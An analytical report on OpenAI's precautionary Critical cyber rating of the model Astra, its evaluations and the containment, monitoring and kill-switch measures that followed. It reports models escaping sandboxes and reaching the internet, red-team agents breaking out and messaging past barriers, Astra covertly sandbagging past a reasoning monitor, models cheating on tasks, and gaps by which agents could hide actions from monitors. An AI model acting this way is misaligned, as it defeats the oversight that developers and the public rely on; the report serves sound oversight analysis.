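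OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High rather than Critical partly because of tests in which the model spent several days at a time searching for flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browsers. OpenAI reported that the model found credible flaws and made some progress in exploiting them, but never produced a complete working attack by itself. The model searched widely enough but was poor at judging which leads deserved more work.

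When OpenAI wrote in August that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, it probably meant that this kind of reason no longer applied. It hasn't said which results changed its mind. The announcement of 7 August contained no scores and didn't name the tests or the experts, and OpenAI published no results on 18 August either. Keeping unfixed flaws secret protects the software's users, but publishing a benchmark score wouldn't reveal those flaws, so OpenAI could probably have published more. For more than three weeks, the public had to trust the flag without seeing the results behind it.

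OpenAI released the first figures on 1 September, when it announced the formal finding. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. All 41 flaws in the test come from V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. According to the system card published two days later, Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

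That perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the flaws are public and Astra may have read about them in training, a problem called contamination. In one example OpenAI gave, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then remembered another published flaw in the same program and used that one. Remembering published flaws is useful to an attacker, but the Critical definition describes a different ability.

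OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Because the set includes flaws disclosed in August, OpenAI probably finished it after the preliminary flag. In an appendix added on 22 September, it reported that Astra scored 31.5%. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released that day, scored 5.5%.

The drop from 100% suggests that contamination had helped Astra a good deal. However, the newer flaws may be harder to exploit, and the two tests use different scoring. ExploitBench gives partial credit and combines the results of five attempts at each flaw. More strikingly, during the second test Astra found and used two zero-days, which it couldn't have memorized because nobody had reported them.

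The best evidence came from assessments in which OpenAI's experts watched Astra attack real products in a laboratory. The experts could step in for safety and check the results but could not offer ideas. Astra worked with up to 64 subagents, additional agents that take on parts of a task. In the browser assessment, it found several previously unknown flaws and built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections and asked Astra to adapt the attack. It succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating system assessment, it went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

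These results remove the objection that had kept GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical, but they leave some doubt about the word "many" in the threshold. OpenAI wrote that its experts had supervised several such assessments, but it described the results of only two and didn't report how many attempts failed. Astra also needed a small amount of human direction, since somebody had to tell it to attack the current version of the browser, but it still had to work out how to defeat the extra protections.

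OpenAI and Irregular also ran other tests on both models:

| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SEC-Bench Pro** | Find flaws in browsers' JavaScript engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| **SRE-Bench** | Work out how programs behave without seeing their source code (best of four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| **Sandbox Bench** | Break software similar to that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
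| **FrontierCyber** (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| **CyScenarioBench** (Irregular) | Complete long attack tasks | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Sandbox Bench bears most directly on security during development. Its software resembles the first layer of protection around models at OpenAI, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. OpenAI stressed that its real systems have further layers behind this software. Even so, the jump from one success to ten would be a good reason to strengthen a research environment before anyone had decided whether Astra was Critical.

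Irregular's results support OpenAI's conclusion less clearly. Astra found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. OpenAI's experts had reported success against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular may have used a stricter definition of "hardened", chosen different products or given the model less time. Neither company has published enough to show which explanation is right.

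The published evidence clearly shows that Astra got further than GPT-5.6 Sol. The case that it could break into many hardened critical systems is weaker and depends on a cautious reading of the threshold. OpenAI may have stronger evidence but be unable to release it. It is still withholding the product names, their detailed configurations and how the attacks worked, because some users may not yet have installed fixes. If OpenAI did classify Astra too strictly, it lost time and money, but that mistake is less worrying than classifying the model too leniently.

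### The reasoning behind "cannot rule out"

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published ten weeks before the company flagged Astra, gives no calculation to justify precautionary classification. The two examples below use invented numbers to show why the practice can make sense.

The first is statistical. Suppose that testers let a model attack a hardened system 20 times and it fails every time. Let *p* be its true chance of success on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the probability of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^20. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, testers can set the probability at 5%:

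(1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

After 20 failures and no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who made five attempts using a model with that success rate would have a slightly better than even chance of getting in at least once. To bring the upper limit below 1%, testers would need about 299 failures and no successes. If each attempt took 12 hours, that would take about 150 days. Testers could run many attempts at once, but they would need more computers and more experts to supervise them.

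Even 299 failures would be less reassuring than they seem, because attempts by the same model on the same target aren't really independent. The model may keep making the same mistake, and better tools might remove that mistake and immediately raise the success rate. The failures would also be little evidence about other targets, and the Critical threshold concerns many systems. Getting this sort of proof before releasing a strong model would take a company a very long time.

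The second illustration concerns the decision. Suppose that precautions cost 1 unit, in delayed research and extra security work, and that a dangerous model without them would cause 50 units of harm. If the probability that the model is dangerous is *q*, the expected harm without precautions is 50 × *q*. If the precautions would prevent all of it, they are worthwhile when

50 × *q* > 1, or *q* > 0.02

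So the company should act once it thinks there is more than a 2% chance that the model is dangerous. At 10%, the expected loss from doing nothing is 5 units, five times the loss from taking precautions. If the precautions prevent only half of the harm, the break-even point rises to 4%, which is still far too low for anyone to say that the model is probably dangerous.

The 14% from the first illustration can't be used as *q* in the second, because it is a success rate that the tests don't rule out, while *q* is the probability that the model is dangerous. To estimate *q*, a company also has to consider how earlier models performed, what its experts think and how closely the tests resemble real attacks. That is why OpenAI's process ends with human judgment rather than a formula.

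The break-even point also depends on whose losses count. A serious cyberattack would mostly hurt people outside the company, while the company pays for the precautions. If the company would bear only a tenth of the 50 units, its own break-even point is 20%, not 2%. A company that considered only its own interests would therefore restrict too few models, even if it estimated the danger perfectly. This is a good argument for giving people outside the company a say in setting the threshold.

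Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would apply to every model, because no number of failed attempts proves that a model lacks a capability. In practice, OpenAI rules out the threshold on incomplete evidence. In September, it rated GPT-6 Sol below Critical because the model performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the automated cyber tests. The SAG considered this sufficient. Comparing a model with an earlier one takes much less work than running hundreds of attempts on real software, and it is sensible if the earlier model was rated correctly, but any mistake in that rating would carry over to the new model.

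So the phrase is best understood as a claim about the arguments available to OpenAI. The company could give a concrete reason to think GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol were below Critical, but could no longer give one for Astra. This standard is workable but vague, because OpenAI hasn't published how good the reason has to be.

### Saturated tests, sandbagging and false alarms

A test is saturated when strong models get nearly everything right. If developers keep relying on saturated tests, they will flag model after model just because the tests are old. There are already signs of this in biology, where OpenAI thinks that two of the three tests on which Astra passed the indicative threshold for High may be saturated.

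OpenAI writes harder tests, but Astra solved 99.2% of SRE-Bench the first time OpenAI included that benchmark in one of its safety reports. Real, up-to-date software is a more durable test because its makers keep fixing flaws and adding protections, but it is expensive to use and requires experts to confirm that an attack worked. The best arrangement is probably the one OpenAI used for Astra, in which cheap tests trigger a preliminary flag and slower assessments determine whether it was correct, though this works only if restrictions begin as soon as the model is flagged.

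Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to deal with. To study it, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from about 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On a programming test, the monitor caught none of Astra's deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that if a model tried to sandbag covertly, the company would "likely be unable to catch it reliably".

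OpenAI told Astra to underperform in these experiments, so they show that Astra can underperform on purpose, but not that it tends to. Sandbagging also can't explain the Critical finding, since it makes a model look weaker than it is. The danger is that a model could be judged safer than it is. For example, OpenAI found that Astra was below High in its ability to speed up AI research, and that finding would be less reliable if Astra had hidden some of its ability.

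The cautious upper estimate that OpenAI prescribes for such cases is hard to calculate. Staff could count the open refusals in the biology tests, but a deliberate wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer, so nobody knows how many to add back to the score. The rule is sound, but staff can apply it only if they first notice the problem, and the evidence from Astra suggests that this is becoming harder.

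Scores can also be misleadingly high. Contamination inflated Astra's ExploitBench result, and some models cheat. According to OpenAI, METR detected so much cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks that it did not consider its measurement of the model's abilities robust. A company that restricts a model because of inflated scores needlessly loses research time and delays a product.

In the second illustration, though, a company that acts at the break-even point should expect most of its flags to be false alarms. Of 50 models that each had a 2% chance of being dangerous, about 49 would turn out to be harmless, and the precautions would still have been justified. A false alarm therefore doesn't by itself show that the flag was a mistake. Critics would also have to show that the precautions were more burdensome than the company assumed, or that it should have known the probability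 was lower. Frequent false alarms do have a drawback that the calculation leaves out, which is that staff may stop taking flags seriously. The Astra case doesn't show how common false alarms are, because it is a single case and OpenAI confirmed the flag.

False alarms are easier to accept if the company keeps testing and lifts the restrictions when the evidence allows. It has more incentive to do so when the restrictions are burdensome. In biology, OpenAI could still release its models. More than a year after its first precautionary classification in that field, it was still using precautionary language about Astra and said that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion, but it reached a finding on Astra's cyber capabilities within weeks.

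## What security a flagged model must run under

A preliminary flag is useful only if it changes the conditions the model runs under. When OpenAI flagged Astra, it had published a security standard for High models but none for Critical ones, so it had to write stricter rules while some of its researchers waited. It introduced most of these rules in July and August 2026. In September a model got onto the internet despite them, and OpenAI tightened the rules again.

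### The High standard and the missing Critical one

Appendix C.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists security controls for High models. They resemble the steps a careful company would take to guard any valuable secret: several layers of protection, access only for people who need it, control over software changes, monitoring for intruders and outside audits. OpenAI presents the list as illustrative, so it can substitute other measures. The same standard applies to High models in all three areas of the framework, which makes sense if the main worry is theft, because a thief can copy the weights of a biology model as easily as those of a model that is good at hacking.

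OpenAI announced its Critical finding on 1 September without adding a list for the Critical level to the appendix. It did say that safeguards at this level must robustly prevent malicious people from using the model for serious attacks, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. But it didn't say how capable a thief the weights must be protected against. In practice, the controls OpenAI had introduced over the summer served as the Critical standard.

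### RAND's five security levels

The RAND Corporation, a US research organization, has published a scale that helps with the question of thieves. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND defined five security levels by the kind of attacker who would probably fail to steal a model's weights:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
- Level 3: organized cybercrime groups, and insiders such as dishonest employees.
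- Level 4: the ordinary operations of the world's most capable hacking organizations, which mostly belong to states.
- Level 5: the top-priority operations of those same organizations.

RAND thought level 5 was unachievable for the time being and that a developer would probably need government help to reach it. Google DeepMind has used the scale in its framework to recommend how well it should protect weights at different capability levels.

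RAND recommends two of OpenAI's measures, encrypting weights and limiting access to them, which both make theft harder. But OpenAI didn't give Astra's environment a RAND level in its August posts, and an outsider couldn't work one out from them. That would require knowing how many people can reach the weights, how many copies exist, what protects the encryption keys, and how the system held up when skilled attackers tested it.

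RAND's security levels were designed to address theft of a model, not a model's escape from its sandbox. A company could protect Astra's weights from a foreign intelligence agency and still let Astra break into someone else's computers. A high RAND level would therefore be good evidence that the weights are hard to steal, but very little evidence that the company could prevent a failure like OpenAI's in July.

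The levels may also need revising now that models can do some of an attacker's work. A criminal group with a model like Astra could attempt operations that used to require a state, and controls that met level 3 in 2024 might no longer meet it.

### The controls OpenAI introduced over the summer

Axios reported that members of OpenAI's technical staff told the Black Hat security conference, earlier in the week the company announced the flag, that it was testing more slowly while it upgraded its security practices.

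The first upgrade was workload isolation. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any workload that runs code from a model or another untrusted source, and for software that a model could compromise through its output. For example, a program that grades a model's work has to open the files the model produced, and a harmful file could exploit a flaw in the grader. If the grader ran outside the sandbox, the model could get out without breaking the sandbox. Researchers have to adapt their jobs to the new sandboxes, which takes a lot of engineering because OpenAI's research code is decentralized and changes often.

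Network isolation limits the damage if a sandbox fails. OpenAI separated risky workloads from the internet and from its other internal networks, so that an attacker who takes over one workload or supporting service can't reach either without getting past another defense. This is somewhat less convenient for researchers, because jobs can't download missing software or consult live websites, and everything they need has to be supplied in advance.

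This separation was incomplete. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that OpenAI kept some connections after July for metrics, logging and authentication (checking the identity of users and programs). Such services are hard to remove because many jobs depend on them, but a model may be able to escape through any of them. When OpenAI later told its own agents to attack the environment, they found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services.

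Encryption makes a stolen file of weights useless to anyone without the key. It matters for checkpoints as well as finished models, because a long training run can leave many saved copies, and a late one may be nearly as capable as the final version. OpenAI announced stronger encryption on 7 August but didn't say whether it covered every checkpoint. Even if it did, a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls that computer may still get them. Encryption will probably also stop researchers from freely copying a checkpoint to another machine for a quick experiment.

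OpenAI also reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that an account keeps even when its owner doesn't need them. An attacker who takes over an account with few privileges gains little. For the same reason, OpenAI removed some services that many jobs shared. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* noted that, according to OpenAI's investigation, the agents in July had exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure. Tighter privileges slow staff down, because they have to request access more often and wait for approval.

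All these controls can weaken as people change the systems around them. OpenAI therefore began investing in continuous security testing, in which its own models simulate attacks on the boundaries, and in better collection of security logs. The tests use computing power, and a serious finding can force a job to stop until somebody fixes the flaw. OpenAI said in August that the whole effort had brought "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research, but it didn't break the cost down by control.

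### Monitoring and the two 30-minute limits

Before July, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents and its most important RL runs, but not every job in which a model used tools. Nobody was monitoring the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

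The system OpenAI described in August works in stages. Activation classifiers inspect the numbers the model computes internally for every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power as a case becomes more worrying. The investigators examine the model's actions, any reasoning it has written down, and the full sequence of events, looking for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find that the model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages OpenAI's safety, security and research teams.

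An example with invented numbers shows why OpenAI needs the middle stage. Suppose models produce 10 billion tokens a day and the classifiers wrongly flag one in a million. That makes 10,000 false alarms, far too many for people to examine each one within half an hour. If the automated investigators correctly dismiss 99.9% of them, ten reach the staff.

Earlier in the year, an OpenAI model for very long tasks had failed during limited internal use in ways the company's previous tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused access to the model and added monitoring of full sequences of actions before letting some staff use it again. This monitoring helps because a series of steps can be harmful even when each step looks innocent.

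OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. If the alert is serious enough to page the teams, they then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This applies the reasoning behind "cannot rule out" to a single job. It is a good rule because staff paged at night don't have to prove that something is wrong before they stop the job.

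The limits allow about an hour between the first sign of trouble and a pause. That is fast compared with an attack like Astra's first browser break-in, which took more than a day. But if a model already has information about a flaw, or comes across a badly configured system, an attack might take only minutes. The first limit is also just a target, and it runs from when the monitoring system detects something. If the classifiers miss the behaviour, neither limit applies.

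Whether a model could hide from the monitors is harder to judge. In OpenAI's sandbagging tests, Astra often got past a monitor that read its written reasoning. Activation classifiers may do better, since they don't rely on what the model writes, but OpenAI gave no detection rates for them in August. The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reported that METR and Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

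### Which work the rules cover

OpenAI applied the security controls and the monitoring to different sets of work. The table shows the arrangement OpenAI described on 18 August. "Inference" means running a model to produce output, and "Sol capability" means roughly the ability of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Work | Monitoring | Security of the environment |
|---|---|---|
| **RL training and evaluations with tools, at Sol capability or above** | Required | Strong isolation for jobs that run untrusted code |
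| **Astra** | From 7 August, required for all inference with tools, including ordinary internal use | Strictest level for all workloads |
| **Cyber-related work with any model** | Required for training and evaluations with tools at Sol capability or above | Strictest level |

Under the last row, a cyber evaluation must run in the same kind of environment as Astra even if OpenAI considers the model High or lower. This is sensible because models that nobody had classified as Critical broke out during a cyber test in July.

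The first row depends on somebody judging correctly that a model has reached Sol capability. OpenAI misjudged a model in this way before the Hugging Face incident. If developers underestimate a new research model and place it below Sol, the rule doesn't require them to monitor its training. Monitoring every tool-using model until tests show that it is weak would be safer, but it would take more computing power, and most of the extra monitoring would probably find nothing.

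### How a workload stops, moves and restarts

After the July break-in, OpenAI restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the paused workloads one by one. Some could restart under the new controls, while others needed changes first.

After Astra was flagged, staff likewise had to stop any of its jobs that didn't meet the stricter requirements, move them to a higher-security environment and make any necessary changes before restarting them. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. On 18 August, 11 days after the flag, a significant number of workloads were still on hold. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs on 1 September, when it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

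OpenAI didn't say in August who approved each restart or what evidence that person needed. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, it proposed that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any RL run on its most advanced models. The documents would cover technical safeguards, how staff operate the run, and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaved. Ideally they would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an aspiration and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

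Six weeks later, OpenAI said that every research workload in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. That is a big improvement on an informal review. But OpenAI had just called this standard aspirational, and six weeks is very little time to reach it, so many of the approved documents are probably much simpler than the safety cases other industries use.

Outside testers need similar protections, because they run dangerous models on systems that the developer doesn't fully control. OpenAI promised in August to give its testing partners recommended security controls for higher-risk evaluations and workloads. It didn't publish the controls or say that partners had to adopt them. The misconfigured outside test of a Meta model that summer suggests a recommendation isn't enough. OpenAI could refuse access to any tester without the controls, but smaller research groups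 might not be able to afford them, and there are already few independent testers.

### The failure of 20 September

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access from an environment that was meant to have none. According to Business Standard, the model used the connection to reach another organization's chatbot. OpenAI reported that it had contained the incident, and it halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference of these models restarted on 1 October.

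Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concluded that the upgrades OpenAI made after July had proved insufficient. This is true of the isolation, the main part of those upgrades, but the monitoring worked better. OpenAI said its monitor had detected the problem, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

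Detection is of limited value if the company can't stop the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's "kill switch" had failed as well, so detection was the only one of the three protections that mattered that day to work. The consequences were milder than in July, partly because the model had found only a narrow connection and used it to talk to a chatbot. A model with the same access and a more harmful aim might have done more damage.

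OpenAI spent the pause looking for other weaknesses. It had teams of agents, powered by its models with the strongest cyber capabilities, attack its research environments. This is red-teaming, in which testers try to break a system so that its owner can fix it. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services. With these, they broke out of their sandboxes, got from one system into another and connected to the live internet. They also managed to exchange messages despite the barriers OpenAI had set up to keep them apart.

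These results are worrying because the August design was meant to ensure that one compromise wouldn't be enough to get out. That is a strong defence against a human intruder who has taken weeks to find a single flaw, but a group of capable agents can keep searching until it finds as many flaws as it needs, then combine them.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Indian Express reported that somebody had fixed the error in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but no new version came out at the time. OpenAI's environment, like everybody else's, is built from many such programs. No company can check all of them by hand, which is a good argument for using strong models as testers.

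OpenAI also reported that the agents found no route to the internet that a model could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, though there may be routes that take more effort. The method is also somewhat circular, because OpenAI relied on its most capable models to find and report holes in an environment built to contain such models. A model could deliberately withhold an escape route it had found. There is no sign that this happened, but relying on model testers alone would be unwise.

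### Training without the live internet

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, states that the company's most advanced models no longer have live internet access during training. They still practise with browsers, programming tools and computer applications, but in what OpenAI calls an "offline world", which contains stored copies of web pages. Agents can communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has approved.

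Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reported OpenAI's view that models don't need the live internet for training or for "most evaluation". This probably holds for programming and mathematics, but it is more doubtful for agents that will book travel or fill in forms, since real websites change and respond in ways that a stored copy can't fully reproduce. Cutting off access may make some models a little worse at such tasks, or mean that certain faults first appear after training.

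OpenAI intends to keep the ban until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". As Engadget pointed out, OpenAI hasn't said what those safeguards would be. The ban is a sensible precaution, but without a stated condition for lifting it, OpenAI can end it whenever it chooses. A published condition, such as a certain number of months of red-teaming without an escape, would make it harder for OpenAI to drop the ban just to stay ahead of a competitor.

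OpenAI also now includes the results of continuous red-teaming in the safety cases it uses to decide whether training and evaluation can proceed. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduced a statement in which the company said it had reserved substantial computing power for this testing.

In its November post on managing risk from training to deployment, OpenAI described its security as a set of layers. Models in training run in sandboxes with limited permissions. Virtual machines (simulated computers with their own operating systems) separate the sandboxes from the underlying hardware, and further boundaries surround the network and the cloud services. OpenAI's agents had escaped from some of its virtual machines during the red-teaming. The company has since fixed many of the flaws the agents used, but it would be surprising if the agents had found every flaw.

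### Control Room

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Control Room gives each job an identification number when a researcher starts it. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system tells Control Room to mark the number as terminated, and the engine then refuses further requests from that job.

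This design is clearly better than leaving each job to stop itself, because researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often. A stop mechanism in that code might be missing or broken, or a model might interfere with it. The inference engines are more uniform, and a model can't produce anything without one. If Control Room stops working, the engines refuse every request until it comes back. According to The Insider, this rule already covered research on the most advanced models at the launch, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The company also checks continually for models running outside the system.

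A stop takes effect within 35 seconds. The delay arises because engines handle an enormous number of requests and briefly store recent permissions to avoid checking each request with Control Room. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. But as CIOL pointed out, the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the instruction. If staff first use all of both their half-hour limits, the whole process takes 60 minutes and 35 seconds, and Control Room accounts for about 1% of it. OpenAI would save much more time by letting monitors stop jobs without waiting for people, which the system allows, but this would interrupt more harmless work.

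CIOL noted that the rest of a research job may continue after termination cuts off its access to the model. A program that the model had already written and started could therefore keep running, and the sandbox and network controls would have to contain it. Control Room also has no control over a stolen copy of the weights on somebody else's computers.

OpenAI hasn't published independent tests of the system or said how often it has stopped jobs and how many of those stops were false alarms, so the 35-second figure is only the company's own claim. An earlier stop control reportedly failed when OpenAI needed it, so regular drills with published results would be more useful than a shorter delay.

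### Wider access inside the company

The ban on live internet access applies to training. Once a model passes the safety review for internal deployment, staff can give it access to more of the internet and to OpenAI's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家's summary of OpenAI's November post. OpenAI acknowledged that this increases the risk. At this stage it relies more on the model's alignment, protections built into its systems and live monitoring, particularly for attempts to get around security limits or send sensitive information to unauthorized destinations.

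There is a reasonable case for this, since an agent that can't read the company's code can't do much work on it, and by this stage OpenAI has tested how the model behaves. But the model still has the ability to break into systems. A flagged model may be contained most strictly while it practises on stored web pages, then get wide access to valuable systems after OpenAI's own review. OpenAI's monitoring of all tool use, introduced for Astra on 7 August, matters most at this stage because there are fewer other barriers to contain the model if monitoring fails.

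### Anthropic's changes in August

When OpenAI described its new controls in August, Anthropic said it did not need a similar slowdown, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Less than two weeks later, on 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is the setting in which a model practises a task, including the tools and systems it can use.

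OpenAI applied its strictest rules to one model and to all cyber work, while Anthropic's pause on training depended on how risky the environment was. An advantage of Anthropic's approach is that it can work even if a new model's ability is misjudged. But someone still has to recognize which environments are dangerous, and the July break-in started in an evaluation that OpenAI had thought was secure.

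Anthropic was stricter than OpenAI about outside testing. OpenAI promised to give its partners recommended controls and planned further tests with them, while Anthropic stopped all external cyber evaluations. The halt removed the risk that such a test would go wrong, as several had that summer, but while it lasted, Anthropic relied more on its own judgment of what its models could do.

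## Where the computing power goes when a model is restricted

Developers train and run AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. When a developer restricts one model, staff can do other research on the GPUs that model would have used. The restriction may then make work on that model safer without slowing the company much. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published figures suggesting that this happened in the week after it flagged Astra, though the figures also fit another explanation.

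### Four restrictions in six weeks

OpenAI slowed its training in four ways that summer. They overlapped, but they covered different work and ended at different times.

| Restriction | What it covered | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| **Shutdown of the container service, 20 July** | Training in which models run code | Temporary, with stricter limits afterwards |
| **Pause in RL training** | The latest models intended for deployment, including some Astra training | Two weeks |
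| **Astra rule, 7 August** | Astra workloads outside a higher-security environment | Until each workload met the new requirements |
| **Hold on the largest RL run** | A large run, apparently for a future version of Astra | Until 28 August |

The July shutdown affected models at every level of ability because many reinforcement learning (RL) tasks require the model to run code in a container, a package that gives a program its own files and software. OpenAI reported that the computing power used for RL fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the stricter environment.

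OpenAI used the two-week pause to strengthen its research environments, try to break into them, and extend its monitoring to more jobs. Only the Astra rule followed directly from the model's cyber test results.

OpenAI held back its largest RL run longer than the others because it wanted better security and more evidence that its models were behaving as intended. In the meantime, it did smaller training runs and evaluations to collect that evidence. Some of the GPUs it had set aside for the largest run may have gone to other experiments in August.

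### The week after the flag

OpenAI measured how many GPUs it allocated to RL work on different classes of model. A class is a group of models with similar capabilities, so "Astra-class" can include more than one version of Astra. In the week after 7 August, Astra-class allocation fell a further 59.2%, while allocation to all other classes rose 17.2%. Measured in GPUs, the rise offset about 85% of the fall.

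OpenAI gave only percentages, but they are enough to work out how large the two groups were relative to each other. The results below are arithmetic from OpenAI's figures, and the company did not publish them itself. Let A be the Astra-class allocation before the flag and B the allocation to all other classes. Astra-class work lost 0.592 × A, and the other classes gained 0.172 × B. Because the gain was about 85% of the loss:

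0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A

The other classes therefore had about 2.9 times as much computing power as Astra beforehand, which is why a 17% rise could make up for most of a 59% fall. If Astra-class work started with 100 units, the week looked like this:

| | Before the flag | The week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Astra-class** | 100 | 41 | −59 |
| **Other classes** | 293 | 343 | +50 |
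| **Total** | 393 | 384 | −9 |
| **Astra-class share of total** | 25% | 11% | |

The total fell by about 2%. OpenAI's 85% is approximate, but if the true figure were anywhere between 80% and 90%, the total would still have fallen by only 1% to 3%.

These numbers cover one week at one company, and only the RL workloads that OpenAI analysed. OpenAI also uses many GPUs for pretraining and for serving customers, so the 2% is not an estimate of how much its research as a whole slowed down. GPU allocation is only a rough measure of research, because researchers may learn less about the next model by using a GPU on an older model than by using it on Astra.

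The August total was "largely unchanged" from an unusually low starting point, because OpenAI had already cut RL training in July. Astra's normal share may have been well above 25%. A comparison with early July would give a much better measure of how far the summer's combined restrictions slowed the company.

Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for Astra-class RL experiments went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. If this was also true just before the flag, more than 50 of Astra's 100 units were going to such tests. A week later Astra had only 41 units in total, so the tests would have lost at least 9. Some tests may have finished, but the Astra rule probably interrupted some safety work, at least for a while. OpenAI hasn't said how much of the extra work on other models was about safety.

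### Substitution or recovery

OpenAI thinks the pattern is consistent with researchers who couldn't use Astra switching some of their training and experiments to other models. It also mentions anecdotal reports of researchers finding new uses for the GPUs.

This is plausible because idle GPUs are expensive. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has estimated that an H100, a chip widely used for AI training, costs $1.50 to $3 an hour to rent. At $2 an hour, 10,000 idle H100s would waste about $3.4 million in a week. OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported in September that demand for Astra had strained the company's systems, even though it had expanded its computing power 9.5-fold since 2023. A company in that position is unlikely to leave many chips unused for long.

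But work on other models might have grown that week even if OpenAI had never flagged Astra. Teams were still recovering from the July shutdown and getting their jobs to run in the stricter environment. If the two-week pause began around the time of the shutdown, it ended in early August, which would have let more RL training restart just as the Astra rule took effect.

Suppose, for illustration, that without the flag, RL work on every class would have grown by 10% that week as teams recovered. The total would then have risen from 393 units to 432. The actual total was 384, so the flag would have reduced RL computing power by about 11%, not 2%. Work on other models would have reached 322 units anyway, so only 21 of the 343 units it used would be substitution. Those 21 units would replace less than a third of what Astra-class work lost, measured against the 110 units it would otherwise have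 had.

The rate of substitution could also have been higher than 85%. If some of Astra's GPUs went to pretraining or to serving customers, they would have been in use but outside the analysed workloads. Records of individual jobs could show where the chips went, and OpenAI could publish a summary without revealing much about its research.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The researchers' reports and the shortage of GPUs make it very likely that some substitution took place. But the 85% describes how two totals changed, not a measured rate of substitution, so it shouldn't be used to forecast the effect of the next restriction.

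### The cost of monitoring and the order of the queue

Some of the computing power now goes to safeguards. In August, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the inference it monitors, though the amount varies a lot between workloads. At 20%, a company with 100 GPUs for both tasks could use about 83 to run the model and would need the other 17 for monitoring.

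The 20% applies only to the part of OpenAI's computing power used for inference. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model's attempts at tasks count as inference, but the updates to its weights don't. If a job uses 70 GPUs for the attempts and 30 for the updates, monitoring would add about 14 GPUs, or 14% of the whole job.

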